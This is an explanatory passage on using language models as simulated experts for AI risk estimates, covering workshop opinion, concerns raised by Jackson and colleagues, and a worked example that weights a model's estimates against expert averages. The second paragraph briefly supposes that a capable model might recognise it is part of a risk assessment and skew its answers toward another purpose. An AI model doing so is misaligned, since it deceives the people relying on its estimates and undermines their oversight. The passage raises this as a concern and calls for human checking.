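The 22 experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling were divided on using language models as simulated experts. Some distrusted the method because it is new and has little empirical support, but there was also a strong wish to test it, since people who understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues add that a model's estimates reflect the make-up of its training data, and cite work that found a bias towards well-documented subjects and inconsistency between models.

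Among the concerns Jackson and colleagues raise, two go beyond accuracy. A language model that estimates the dangers of AI is assessing the same kind of system as itself, and a more capable one might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give answers that serve some other purpose. Policymakers may also trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even if its forecasts are as good. Jackson and colleagues call for hybrid methods in which people oversee and check the automated estimates.

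When some rows of a table have enough expert answers and others have few, the proxy-task idea could be used to combine a model's estimates with the experts'. Suppose the firm asks a model about all four kinds of project without showing it any of the experts' answers, and gets 0.20, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.75. The experts' averages for the first three rows are 0.14, 0.58 and 0.33, so the model is typically off by about 0.09. If a single expert is typically off by 0.10, the model's estimate counts as about 1.2 expert answers. The last row has two expert answers averaging 0.90, so its combined estimate is (2 × 0.90 + 1.2 × 0.75) / 3.2 = 0.84.

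The calculation assumes that the model is no worse on the rare row than on the common ones, which cannot be established from three rows. It also treats the experts' averages as the truth. The weight stays at 1.2 whether the 0.75 came from one persona or from the average of a hundred.
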